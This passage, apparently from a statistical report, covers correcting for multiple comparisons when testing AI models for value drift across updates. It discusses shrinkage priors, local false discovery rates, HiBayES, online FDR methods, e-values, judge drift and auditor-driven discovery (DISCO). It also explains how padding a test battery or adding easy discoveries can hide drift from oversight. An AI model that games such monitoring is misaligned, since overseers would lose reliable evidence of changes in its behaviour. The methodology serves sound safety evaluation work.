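A normal prior shrinks a large, isolated change too much. Suppose one trait's measured shift was 8 points, a z of 4, and the squared z values of the other 19 traits averaged 1, as they would if nothing else had changed. The average over all 20 is 1.75, so B is 0.43, and the evaluator estimates the large shift at 3.4 points, with an interval from 0.9 to 6.0 that excludes the measured 8 points.

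When only one trait in a battery drifts, shrinkage also requires a larger z to flag it than Bonferroni's correction does (3.36 instead of 3.02). A safety evaluator would want the opposite, because an update that damages only acceptance of oversight is a serious failure, and the stability of 19 other traits is poor evidence that the damage is small.

The problem arises because the tails of the normal curve fall so fast that the prior gives an isolated large shift almost no probability. A prior with heavier tails, such as a Cauchy distribution, pulls small shifts strongly toward zero and leaves large ones mostly unchanged. With a Cauchy prior with a scale of 1 point, a measured shift of 2 points becomes 0.7, while a shift of 8 points becomes 6.7. The normal prior in the example multiplies both by 0.43.

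Even a heavy-tailed prior can shrink a surprising estimate substantially. Gelman and colleagues discuss a survey in which 52% of babies born to parents rated "very attractive" were girls, compared with 44% for other parents. The difference had a t-value of 2.43, but known differences in sex ratios are usually below one percentage point. An analysis with a heavy-tailed prior gave an estimate of well under one point and only a 58% probability that the effect was positive. Evaluators rarely know as much about how far values normally drift, so their choice of prior is more open to dispute.

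### Allowing for traits that did not change

Another option is a prior that gives each trait some probability of not having changed at all and spreads the rest over possible shifts. This brings back the null hypothesis that Gelman and colleagues object to, and lets the evaluator estimate the probability that each trait is unchanged.

Whether there is any correction for multiple comparisons depends on how the evaluator sets that probability. *BayesVarSel* (2016), which describes a software package for choosing variables in regression, reports that James Scott and James Berger reached this conclusion in 2006. The same reasoning applies when the question is whether a trait drifted rather than whether a variable matters. Twenty traits can be divided into changed and unchanged in 2²⁰ ways. Giving each division the same probability provides no correction, because it is equivalent to giving each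 trait an independent 50% chance of having drifted, so the evidence needed for one trait stays the same however many others the evaluator tests.

Scott and Berger proposed making every possible number of changed traits equally likely, then dividing that probability equally among the sets of that size. For k changed traits out of m, the probability of a particular set is

1 / [(m + 1) × C(m, k)],

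where C(m, k) is the number of sets of k traits. With 20 traits, the probability that nothing changed is 1/21, and the probability that O1 alone changed is 1/420. Before seeing any data, a change in O1 alone is therefore 20 times less likely than no change, which is much like Bonferroni's division by 20. The penalty eases as evidence of other changes builds up. If nine other traits have clearly changed, the odds that a particular tenth one has changed too are 10 to 11.

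The posterior probability that a trait did not change is closely related to the local false discovery rate, which Bradley Efron and colleagues introduced in 2001 for gene studies. If π₀ is the share of unchanged traits, f₀ the distribution of z for unchanged traits and f₁ the distribution for changed ones, then

local FDR(z) = π₀ × f₀(z) / [π₀ × f₀(z) + (1 − π₀) × f₁(z)].

*Determination of the differentially expressed genes in microarray experiments using local FDR* (Aubert, Bar-Hen and colleagues, 2004) recommends the local false discovery rate because the ordinary rate describes a whole list, while researchers also want a figure for each gene. *A unified approach to false discovery rate estimation* (Strimmer, 2008) calls the ordinary rate "tail area-based". It covers every result at least as extreme as a given z, whereas the local rate covers only results at that z, so stronger results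 can't make a borderline flag look more reliable than it is.

The table gives the local FDR in the battery for two values of π₀. In each case, the true shifts of changed traits follow a normal distribution whose width is set to match the battery's average squared z.

| Trait | z | If half of traits are unchanged | If 70% are unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 3.5 | 1.6% | 3% |
| A1 | 3.1 | 4.5% | 9% |
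| O1 | 3.0 | 5.7% | 11% |
| H2 | 2.55 | 14% | 28% |
| O2 | 2.5 | 15% | 30% |
| H3 | 2.2 | 24% | 44% |
| F1 | 2.0 | 31% | 53% |

Efron often used a local FDR cut-off of 20%. With that cut-off, the evaluator would flag five traits under the first assumption and three under the second. Under a stricter rule, the evaluator would add flags, strongest first, as long as their average local FDR stayed below 5%. That would give three flags under the first assumption and only H1 under the second.

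The battery's results are about 2.5 times as probable under the simple normal model, in which every trait moved a little, as under a model in which half the traits did not move. That evidence is too weak to settle which assumption is better. The two would be much easier to tell apart with thousands of genes instead of 20 traits.

*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) replaces the normal distribution with the weaker assumption that the true effects follow some distribution with a single peak at zero, so that small effects are more common than large ones. The method estimates the distribution's shape from the data. The estimate can have heavy tails where the data support them, though 20 traits provide little information about the shape of a tail.

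Stephens's method also uses each effect and its standard error separately, instead of combining them into one z or p-value. This makes no difference in the battery, where every standard error is 2 points. But if O2 had a shift of 10 points and a standard error of 4, its z would still be 2.5 and BH would treat it as before. Under the simple normal prior with a spread of 2.9 points, B would fall to 0.35 for that trait, and the probability that the true shift went the other way would rise from 2% to 7%. A noisy measurement is more likely to produce a large shift by chance, and the amount of noise can't be judged from the p-value alone.

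### Pooling within domains

Scott and Donald Berry's 2004 model for drug side effects adds a level, the body system, between the single effect and the whole list. Effects in the same body system share a distribution, and the systems' averages share another. *Statistical methods for the analysis of adverse event data*, a review of methods for drug trials, notes that the model shrinks a large difference in one side effect toward zero if the others in its body system show small differences. Many later models build on this approach. *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection* lists seven Bayesian models with three levels.

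For a value battery, domains take the place of body systems. Because direction now matters, the evaluator has to score every trait so that a fall means the same thing, such as less aligned behavior. Suppose all 20 shifts were falls, domain averages varied around zero with a spread of 2 points, and traits varied around their domain's average with the same spread. With four traits per domain, the estimate for each trait is half its own measured shift plus a third of its domain's average shift.

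| Trait | Measured shift (points) | Domain average | Estimate without domains | Estimate with domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 7.0 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| A1 | 6.2 | 2.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| O1 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| H3 | 4.4 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 3.7 |

A1 had a larger measured shift than O1 but now ranks below it, because the other harm avoidance traits barely moved. H3's related traits raise its estimate. Its interval extends 3.0 points on either side of that estimate, so the evaluator flags it along with the usual five.

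In practice the evaluator has to estimate both spreads, and five domains are too few to do that well. In the battery, the variance of the shifts within domains is 4.02, almost exactly the 4.00 that noise alone would produce. If all the shifts were falls, an evaluator using empirical Bayes would conclude that the traits in each domain had moved together, and would give them nearly the same estimate. A4, with a measured shift of 0.4 points, would get an estimate of about 2.0 and an interval that excludes zero. The evaluator would flag all 12 traits in three domains. A prior that ruled out very small spreads within domains would prevent this, but the evaluator would then be relying on the prior for the answer.

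### Hierarchical models in language-model evaluation

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute for this kind of analysis. One of its statistical models gives each AI model an overall score, with domain scores that vary around it and subdomain scores that vary around their domain's score. The statistical model works in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a success rate p, which keeps estimated success rates between 0% and 100%.

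They used it to compare Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on two coding benchmarks and two reading benchmarks. On DS-1000, a set of data science problems, the 95% intervals were 34–40% for Claude and 47–53% for GPT-4o. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about short passages, the intervals were 75–78% for Claude and 80–83% for GPT-4o. Ordinary t-tests found the same two differences.

Luettgau and colleagues say that no adjustment for multiple comparisons is necessary because a single statistical model estimates all the parameters at once, and the UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary for practitioners repeats the claim. But this protects against false flags only as far as it shrinks the estimated differences between AI models, and with thousands of questions, the estimates here hardly changed.

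Some of the protection comes from the decision rule rather than from shrinkage. Luettgau and colleagues call two AI models different only if their intervals don't overlap. For two scores with equal and independent noise, this requires a z of about 2.77, or a p-value of 0.006. Even without shrinkage, 20 unchanged and independent traits would produce at least one false flag about 11% of the time, compared with 64% at a p-value threshold of 0.05. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), which presents another Bayesian method for evaluating language models, uses the same rule.

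The structure of the HiBayES model is a bigger difficulty for measuring drift. How strongly it pools scores depends on how much they differ between subdomains, not between AI models. If one version scored 95% on honesty and 40% on fairness, the estimated variation between traits would be large and the scores would shrink very little, even if no trait had changed since the previous version. An evaluator would need to add a separate term for each trait's shift between versions and let those terms share a distribution centered on zero. HiBayES is flexible enough to allow this and mentions comparing evaluations "separated in time" as a possible use, but none of its three examples does so.

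Their test for stability is also risky. They call two AI models equivalent if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. If an evaluator asked the old version 1,000 questions and the new version 20, the old version's interval might run from 70% to 75% and the new version's from 50% to 90%. They would call the versions equivalent, although the new one could be 20 points worse. Using an equivalence margin avoids this problem.

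The priors are fairly strong in the comparison of Claude and GPT-4o, although Luettgau and colleagues describe them as "mildly informative" and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, criticize them as non-informative. The prior for each spread puts 95% of the probability below 0.2 log-odds units, or about 5 percentage points for scores near 50%. Claude's coding and reading scores, 47% and 84%, are 1.8 units apart. Thousands of questions easily outweighed the prior there, but it could dominate in a small value battery. With 30 questions on a trait and a spread fixed at 0.1, a score near 50% would keep only about 7% of its measured distance from the average.

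Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues propose using a set of plausible priors and reporting the range of results. An evaluator could do the same for drift. In the battery, H1, A1 and O1 are flagged at every prior spread from 1.8 to 4.7 points, while H2, O2 and H3 are flagged at only some of them.

Bayesian methods can also determine how many questions to ask. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops testing once the 97% interval for a score is narrower than a chosen width, normally 5 percentage points. In tests on nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, it would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points.

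Testing two versions to that precision could still miss a fair amount of drift, since the minimum detectable drift is about 4.6 points if the intervals are accurate and the noise in the two scores is independent. But the intervals may not be accurate. In Pilditch's simulations of yes-or-no scores, intervals meant to contain the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. He says the tool guarantees the width of an interval, not how often it contains the true value.

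The tool is designed to stop later when a score is below 1%, so that it doesn't miss rare successes. In a value battery, the rare events are usually failures, because a well-behaved model gives the aligned answer nearly every time. The tool doesn't stop later for scores near 100%, so an evaluator should use the share of misaligned answers as the score.

Pilditch mentions drift only as something that could invalidate a result if the model changed during testing. He tested his method on benchmarks of ability, not on changes in values between versions, as did Luettgau and colleagues and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares HiBayES with three simpler methods and finds that its estimates of performance are the most stable when data are scarce, but it does not test changes in values either. The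 false-flag rate of these statistical models in a drift study is therefore unknown. An evaluator could measure it by fitting one of them to repeated runs of an unchanged AI model, as in Kaplan's null test. Fitting it next to an AI model with a deliberate change in a single trait would show how much of that change remains after shrinkage.

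## Repeated updates and hypotheses found along the way

Testing a model on 20 traits after every monthly update takes 240 tests a year. Suppose none of the updates changes anything and the evaluator applies the Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) procedure at 5% to the 20 tests from each update. Each update then has a 5% chance of producing a false flag. If the results are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in the year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

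To limit errors over the whole year, an evaluator needs a method that doesn't require knowing how many updates will follow. A related problem arises within a single update if the evaluator, or a language model working as an auditor, adds new traits to test after testing has begun.

### New comparisons and repeated looks

Each update brings a new null hypothesis, for example that version 6 behaves like version 5. Looking repeatedly at one comparison is a different problem, because the null hypothesis stays the same while the data grow. An evaluator might ask both versions 50 more questions every day, recalculate the p-value each evening, and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05. If the trait hasn't changed, the chance of a false flag is 14% after five looks and 19% after ten. An evaluator who keeps looking indefinitely is certain to get a false flag eventually.

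When a model is updated repeatedly, the evaluator also has to choose what to compare each version with. Comparing it with its predecessor can miss slow drift. If a trait falls by 1 point per update and the standard error is 2, an uncorrected test has an 8% chance of flagging any one step. After 12 updates the trait has fallen by 12 points, which a comparison with the original version would almost certainly detect.

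But if every comparison uses the same stored scores from the original version, an error in those scores affects every comparison. Suppose half the noise variance in each comparison comes from the original version's score, and that score was 2.8 points too low, which is two of its standard errors. Every later version then appears to have risen by about 2.8 points. An uncorrected test of an unchanged trait has a 22% chance of a false flag at each update, and a 95% chance of at least one in 12 updates.

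### Spending an error budget and earning it back

Online FDR control limits the false discovery rate (FDR) over a stream of tests when the evaluator must decide on each one before seeing the next. Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari proposed the LORD method for this, and Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues improved it in 2017. The evaluator starts with a small error allowance, uses part of it on every test, and gets more each time they flag drift.

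The improved version needs an FDR limit α, a starting budget w smaller than α, and a list of decreasing fractions γ₁, γ₂, γ₃ and so on that add up to at most 1. If the earlier flags came at tests τ₁, τ₂, τ₃ and so on, the significance level for test t is

αₜ = w × γ₍ₜ₎ + (α − w) × γ₍ₜ₋τ₁₎ + α × [γ₍ₜ₋τ₂₎ + γ₍ₜ₋τ₃₎ + …].

The first term spreads the starting budget over all future tests. Each flag adds more budget, which the evaluator spreads over the tests that follow.

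Suppose α is 0.05, w is 0.025 and γⱼ is 1/(j(j + 1)), which gives 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on. The evaluator runs one test per update, using Simes's p-value for the null hypothesis that none of the 20 traits changed. For the invented battery, this p-value is 20 × 0.00047, or 0.0094. The table puts the battery first and adds five invented updates:

| Update | p-value | Level | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
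| 1 | 0.0094 | 0.0125 | yes |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.0167 | no |
| 3 | 0.0040 | 0.0063 | yes |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.0283 | no |
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.0104 | no |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.0056 | no |

An unchanged update tested at level αₜ has at most an αₜ chance of being falsely flagged, so the sum of the levels is a cautious estimate of the number of false flags. Here the levels sum to 0.080, and dividing by the two flags gives an estimated false share of 4%. The budget rule keeps this estimate at or below 5% because the levels can never sum to more than 0.05 per flag. BH uses the same estimate for a single list of tests.

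If nothing changes, the levels before the first flag add up to at most w, so the chance of any false flag is at most 2.5%, however many updates follow. But a long quiet period makes the test very strict. With no earlier flags, the level falls to 0.0042 at the second update and 0.00016 at the twelfth. The battery's p-value of 0.0094 would be too high to pass even at the second update. Timing also matters after a flag, since update 5 would have passed if it had come one place earlier.

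LORD flags whole updates in this example. If the evaluator then runs BH within the first update at the same level of 0.0125, only H1 passes, whereas five traits pass when the evaluator considers that update on its own and runs BH at 5%.

A developer could also earn budget too easily. If an update is meant to make the model refuse fewer requests, a test for that change will almost certainly flag it correctly, and the evaluator can use the extra budget on doubtful results elsewhere. The evaluator should therefore keep tests for intended changes out of the stream.

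LORD's proof that the FDR stays below 5% assumes independent p-values. A weaker guarantee, which limits the ratio of the average number of false flags to the average number of flags, requires only that each unchanged update's p-value remain valid whatever the earlier results were. Neither condition holds when updates share a stored baseline. If the baseline measurement is off by chance, false flags become more likely at every update compared with it, and each flag also raises the significance level for the next test. Comparing each version with its predecessor causes a similar problem if the evaluator reuses the scores. If version 5 scores too high by chance, for example, that error looks like a rise at one update and a fall at the next.

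The solution is to rerun the old version for every comparison. An evaluator who can't do that can stop earning budget and test update t at 0.05 × γₜ. By the union bound, this keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another, but the test levels can only fall with each update.

Ramdas and colleagues later developed SAFFRON, which resembles Storey's method for BH. Only tests with p-values above a chosen cut-off use up the budget, so SAFFRON can set higher significance levels when many hypotheses are false. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) recommends SAFFRON for medical prediction systems with many monitors running at once. The paper also recommends an e-value procedure that can handle both repeated looks and shared baselines.

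### Evidence as winnings from a bet

An e-value is a statistic that averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be thought of as the money left after starting with $1 and betting against that hypothesis. The bets are set so that nobody can expect to profit if the null hypothesis is true, so a large sum is evidence against it.

Take the earlier example of McNemar's test, in which 14 answers flipped between two versions, 11 for the worse and three for the better. Before each flip, the evaluator bets half the money that it will be for the worse. A correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5, which averages 1 if the trait did not change. After the 14 flips, the evaluator has

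1.5¹¹ × 0.5³ = $10.81.

The running total is an e-process, so it is a valid e-value whenever the evaluator decides to stop. In 1939, Jean Ville proved that under the null hypothesis, the chance that such a total ever reaches $20 is at most 1/20. If the evaluator stops on reaching $20, the average final total is still at most $1, so at most one game in 20 can finish that high.

The evaluator can therefore check the total after every flip and flag the trait once it reaches $20. At $10.81 the evidence is too weak to flag the trait, but the evaluator can validly ask more questions. If the next two flips are also for the worse, the total rises to $24.33 and the evaluator flags the trait. An ordinary p-value would become invalid if the evaluator asked more questions after seeing it.

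This freedom makes the test less sensitive. The exact one-sided p-value for the 14 flips was 0.029, which would pass a single planned test at the 5% level, but even the best fixed stake chosen in hindsight would have produced only $11.36.

Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used tests that allow repeated looks at the data to monitor 137,154 posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. They tracked what users wrote about, not a model's values, but their system lets researchers add or drop topics in response to the data. It divides the error rate among the topics on the current list.

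The researchers report that the system could have raised an alert about growing use of ChatGPT for therapy as early as October 29, 2024, months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged such effects. Dividing the error rate among more topics usually delayed alerts by only a few weeks. The quality of the measurements mattered far more, since a topic detector trained on the first 16 weeks of posts never raised an alert about therapy. The early date makes the system look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers chose which topics to test after learning that posts about therapy had increased.

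The guarantee for topics also covers only the period since the list last changed. At the 10% error rate Dai and colleagues used, an evaluator who revised a list of traits at every update would face a new 10% risk each time, rather than 10% for the whole year.

### Flagging traits with e-values

In 2022, Ruodu Wang and Aaditya Ramdas published the e-BH procedure, which applies BH to the reciprocals of e-values. With K traits, the evaluator finds the largest k for which the kth-largest e-value is at least

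K/(kα).

The evaluator then flags the traits with the k largest e-values. For 20 traits and an FDR of 5%, the requirement is 400/k.

To prove this, suppose the procedure flags R traits. Each false flag adds 1/R to the false discovery proportion (FDP). A flagged trait's e-value E is at least K/(Rα), so 1/R ≤ αE/K. The FDP is therefore at most the sum of αE/K over all unchanged traits. Each of their e-values averages at most 1, so the sum averages at most α × K₀/K, where K₀ is the number of unchanged traits.

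Dependence makes no difference because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, however the terms are related. This holds even when traits share questions, updates share a baseline, or the evaluator chooses which trait to test next based on earlier results.

The drawback of this generality is clear in the battery. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is E = 0.5/√p, which averages exactly 1 if p is evenly spread between 0 and 1.

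| Trait | p-value | E = 0.5/√p | After boosting | Required at this rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 153 | 400 |
| A1 | 0.0019 | 11.5 | 76 | 200 |
| O1 | 0.0027 | 9.6 | 64 | 133 |
| H2 | 0.0108 | 4.8 | 32 | 100 |
| O2 | 0.0124 | 4.5 | 30 | 80 |

The evaluator flags no traits, although Holm's method, also valid under any dependence, flags three. A single trait would need a p-value of about 0.0000016, or a shift of 9.6 points, to be flagged.

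Wang and Ramdas also described boosting, which recovers some of this loss. In the battery, e-BH reacts only when an e-value crosses one of the 20 levels 400, 200, 133 and so on down to 20, so the part of an e-value that lies between two levels is wasted. If the evaluator knows how e-values behave for unchanged traits, they can multiply all the e-values by a constant chosen so that the average for unchanged traits, after rounding down to the nearest level, is 1. Here the constant is about 6.6, and no trait passes even after the multiplication.

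It is better to calculate e-values directly from the scores. If the noise is normal and the evaluator wants to detect drift of 2.8 standard errors in either direction, a suitable e-value is

E = [exp(2.8z − 3.92) + exp(−2.8z − 3.92)] / 2.

This gives H1 an e-value of 179, nearly eight times as high as the converted one, but it is still well below 400.

In 2025, Ziyu Xu, Lasse Fischer, Aaditya Ramdas and others showed that a form of closed testing always flags at least as many traits as e-BH. To flag a set of R traits, the evaluator checks that every possible group of traits containing r of them has an average e-value of at least r/(Rα). For a set containing only H1, every group that includes H1 must average at least 1/α.

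With the direct e-values, the lowest such average is 11.7, for a group of 17 traits. This meets the threshold of 10 for an FDR of 10%, but not the threshold of 20 for 5%. Ordinary e-BH at 10% requires an e-value of 200 for a single flag, so it would miss H1. The improvement is small, and an evaluator with a fixed battery and one planned comparison still does better with Holm's method. E-values are more useful when the evaluator doesn't know in advance how much data to collect or which traits to test.

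### When the judge changes instead of the model

The developer of the automated judge may also update it without notice during repeated monitoring. A stricter judge can make every later version of the tested model look worse.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the product with an anchor set, a fixed collection of answers that people have already scored. The current judge scores one of these answers after every few new ones. Because the anchors never change, any shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores must come from the judge. One group of e-processes monitors this gap, and another monitors the product.

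If only the product monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is that the product changed. If the anchor monitor raises an alarm first, or within a set number of items after the product alarm (the guard window), the verdict is that the judge changed. The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge can set off the product monitor before enough anchors have appeared.

Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and ratings of summaries. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came at item 300. When nothing changed, the anchor monitor raised a false alarm in 2 of 60 runs (3%) for each kind of data. A rolling z-test, which compared recent anchor scores with the baseline at the 5% level after every new observation, raised one in 75% of runs with answers and 67% with summaries. An older detection method with a threshold tuned on extra data kept false alarms to 8% with answers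 and 3% with summaries, but it detected a real change of judge from one Gemini model to another in only 8% and 40% of runs, respectively. The e-processes detected that change in 97% and 83%.

That new judge was more lenient, so it could not have made the product look worse. A harder test used the old judge with stricter instructions. With a guard window of 50 items, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers. Widening the window to 300 items reduced these errors to 10, and reduced errors on summaries from five to none.

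Li concludes that the method guarantees a limit on how often it attributes a change in the judge to the product, but the proof limits only the opposite error, attributing a change in the product to the judge. Whether the method attributes a change to the product depends on which monitor raises an alarm first. With 50 anchors instead of 200, and one anchor score for every 20 items instead of every five, the method attributed a simulated judge change to the product in 48 of 60 runs on assistant answers and 58 of 60 on summaries.

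The limit on false alarms also assumes that an unchanged judge would give the anchors exactly the same average score as at the start. This holds if the judge always scores the same answer the same way. But many judges vary a little between runs, so a baseline from a single run would be slightly off, and that error would cause a false alarm in a long enough stream. An evaluator should score the anchors several times at the start and allow a small tolerance.

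For a value battery, the old version's stored answers can partly replace human-scored anchors. If the current judge grades both versions' answers together, a change in the judge since the last update affects both sets of scores. Anchors are still useful for showing that the judge has changed and on which traits, but the e-value needed for an alarm grows with the number of traits. It was 100 for Li's five rating scales and would be 400 for 20 traits at the same 10% error rate.

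### Traits proposed while testing

Language models can now act as auditors that question another model and propose patterns in its behavior. In the Google DeepMind paper *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how many of these patterns are real. They ran five kinds of auditor, from one that asked the model about itself to an "investigator agent" that kept a research log and used it to choose its next questions. None of the auditors used statistical tests, and each had an estimated FDR of about 0.4 or higher, averaged over the tasks.

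The researchers then added e-BH. The auditor spent half its queries proposing patterns and half testing them on new answers, much as Pope and colleagues tested GPT-5's descriptions on new prompts. With a target of 0.1, this brought the FDR close to or below the target in most cases, but it lost 36% of the true discoveries on average. The FDR stayed too high in some cases, such as 0.29 for one auditor on one of the image tasks. Madras and colleagues suggest that this auditor's hypotheses may sometimes have been too vague to test properly.

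Part of the loss occurs because e-BH needs the number of hypotheses, K, in advance. If an auditor has 900 queries and uses them 30 at a time, it could test up to 30 hypotheses, so flagging a single one at an FDR of 10% requires an e-value of at least 300. If the auditor tests only ten, the threshold is still 300, three times what it would have been with K = 10.

The evaluator can't set K to the final number of hypotheses, because the auditor may have chosen that number to suit the results. Suppose the auditor has tested nine hypotheses and one has an e-value of 90. Stopping there would make the required e-value exactly 90, while testing a tenth would raise it to 100. If the auditor stopped for that reason, K would depend on the e-values, and the e-values divided by K could average more than the proof of e-BH allows.

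Madras and colleagues' method, DISCO, solves this by hiding most of the results from the auditor. It works as follows:

1. The auditor proposes a new hypothesis or returns to an earlier one.
2. It sends a batch of new queries to the model, and a statistical test turns the answers into a p-value.
3. The program converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.
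4. The auditor learns only which broad range the total falls in, such as "below 0.99" or "50 or more".
5. The program closes a hypothesis to further testing once its total reaches a maximum, 50 in the main experiments, or once it has had a set number of batches, there three.
6. When the queries run out, the program applies e-BH with K equal to the number of hypotheses actually tested, at a level adjusted for the information that the auditor received.

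The guarantee rests on the closing rule, on hiding the exact results, and on two further assumptions. The p-values of true null hypotheses must follow a known distribution, and each answer must depend only on its own query, not on earlier ones. With just two ranges, below the maximum and at or above it, the limit is

FDR ≤ α × A + K̄ × P.

Here A is the highest average total for a true null hypothesis that stays below the maximum, P is the chance that such a hypothesis reaches the maximum, and K̄ is the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. In one setting with α = 0.05 and a maximum of 200, A is 1.00, P is 0.00006 and K̄ is 30, so the limit is 5.2%. With a maximum of 50 and more aggressive bets, the limit is 12%.

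The main experiments used a tighter version that the program calculates after the run. It limits the FDR to 10% if no true null hypothesis reached the maximum. The chance that one did averaged about 3%, so the overall limit is closer to 13%.

The researchers used five tasks, in which auditors looked for:

- dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English
- requests that it answers without hedging words such as "perhaps"
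- prompts that make it draw cats of a particular color unusually often
- prompts that make it draw mostly right-handed people
- visual patterns that it can reflect accurately across a vertical line

There is no list of a model's true behaviors to check against, so Madras and colleagues tried to replicate each discovery with 100 new queries. They counted a discovery as true if its new p-value was at most 0.05. They estimated the FDR with Storey's method, which doubles the share of new p-values above 0.5.

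| Method | True discoveries per run (text / images) | Estimated FDR (text / images) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent alone | 4.0 / 3.5 | 0.27 / 0.53 |
| Investigator agent with e-BH | 3.0 / 2.4 | 0.02 / 0.10 |
| E-processes with K set in advance | 4.4 / 4.1 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
| DISCO | 7.1 / 6.9 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Flag any total above 10 | 7.9 / 5.9 | 0.01 / 0.01 |

The fairest comparison is with the third row, where the auditor also tests hypotheses in batches but K is the maximum the budget allows. DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than that method. Hiding the exact totals from the auditor did not seem to hurt the search. On the text tasks, auditors that saw only broad ranges made 8.9 true discoveries per run, compared with 5.3 for those that saw the exact totals, although the second group had to meet a stricter standard of evidence. On the reflection task, DISCO made about one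 true discovery per run, no better than the simpler methods.

The rule in the last row does not correct for the number of hypotheses, yet its FDR was just as low. This suggests that most of the hypotheses the auditors tested this way were true, so a correction had few false discoveries to prevent. In a simulation where real patterns were rare, the same rule exceeded its FDR target and DISCO did not. A search for drift after a small update would probably be closer to the simulation.

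The replication method can also overestimate the FDR, because it counts a discovery twice if its new p-value is well above 0.5. For the auditor that asked the model about itself, the estimate on the right-handedness task was 0.72, but only 49% of its discoveries failed to replicate. A false discovery should fail to replicate at least 95% of the time, so the true share of false discoveries was probably at most about 52%. Using the simple failure rate for every auditor still gives averages of about 0.4 or more, so the case for correcting their results holds.

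A successful replication shows that a pattern holds for one way of generating prompts, and Madras and colleagues did not test whether it also holds for others. They studied one model at a time and did not study values. To look for drift, an auditor could propose hypotheses such as "the new version flatters users more when they mention their job" and test them on answers from both versions, as long as neither changes during the run. The auditor could not reword a hypothesis after seeing the answers and keep the evidence already collected, because the running total applies only to the original wording. Madras and colleagues leave methods that would allow this to future work.

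## How the choice of test family changes what a study reports

Every correction described so far controls an error rate over a family of tests that the evaluator chooses. Holm's method provably keeps the chance of any false flag at or below 5% for any family, but there is no proof of which tests the family should include. In the invented battery, changing the family alone can change the number of flags from one to seven.

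### The same 20 traits in different families

Every row of the table uses the same 20 shifts from the battery, and only the grouping of tests into families changes. The last two rows add another 20 traits, but the counts include only flags on the original 20.

| Family | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg (BH) | Shrinkage with a normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each trait alone | 7 | 7 | not possible |
| Each domain of four traits | 5 | 6 | 6 |
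| All 20 traits | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All 20, plus 20 unchanged traits | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| All 20, plus 20 traits that moved by 20 points | 3 | 6 | 7 |

When each domain is its own family, Holm's first threshold rises from 0.0025 to 0.0125 and its second to 0.0167, which adds H2 and O2 to the significant results. BH also adds H3, because its p-value of 0.0278 is below the third threshold of 0.0375.

Treating each domain as a separate family raises the error rate for the study as a whole. Each of the five domains has at most a 5% chance of a false flag. If nothing changed and the domains are independent, the chance of at least one false flag can reach 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Whether that matters depends on who uses the results. If five teams each look after one domain, each team faces the 5% risk that the evaluator meant to control, but a manager who delays the release whenever any team reports a flag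 has up to a 23% chance of delaying a model that hasn't changed.

The 20 unchanged traits in the fourth row all have z values below 1.9, and their average squared z is 1, as expected from noise alone. None of them gets a flag, but adding them reduces Holm's flags from three to one, because A1's threshold falls from 0.00263 to 0.00128. Adding them also affects shrinkage. It lowers the estimated spread of the true shifts, so H1's estimate drops from 4.8 points to 3.6, and a flag requires a z of 2.74 instead of 2.38. So an evaluator who pools traits instead of correcting p-values still has to decide which traits to pool.

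A developer who would rather not report drift therefore has a reason to publish a long battery. A researcher can also lengthen the battery innocently, for example by splitting privacy into ten finer traits for detail. Even H1, which has the strongest evidence in the battery, would lose its Holm flag after about 90 such additions.

### Making room for false flags with easy discoveries

Adding traits that obviously moved has the opposite effect on BH. In the last row of the table, the new traits take the first 20 places in the sorted list, so H1 moves from first place to 21st. Its threshold is now 21 × 0.05/40, or 0.026. H3, in 26th place, has a threshold of 0.0325 and now passes, although the evidence about H3 hasn't changed.

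The statisticians Helmut Finner and Markus Roters pointed out this weakness in 2001. BH limits the share of flags that are false, so every correct flag allows more false ones. Suppose the original 20 traits were all unchanged and independent. BH would falsely flag at least one of them if their lowest p-value was at most 0.026, which happens about 41% of the time. The false discovery rate (FDR) would still be only 2.5%, because one false flag among 21 is a small share. With enough obvious changes, BH barely corrects at all, as in the earlier example with 35 correct flags.

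Holm's method doesn't have this problem. After 20 correct flags, 20 tests remain and the next threshold is 0.05/20, the same as if the family had never included the obvious changes. Shrinkage is more vulnerable than BH. The large shifts inflate the estimated spread, so all seven flags from the uncorrected tests return.

This can happen without anyone cheating, because the changes an update was meant to make will usually pass easily and loosen the threshold for every other trait. As with LORD, the evaluator can avoid this by keeping the intended changes separate, in this case by testing them as their own family.

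### A result that depends on the count

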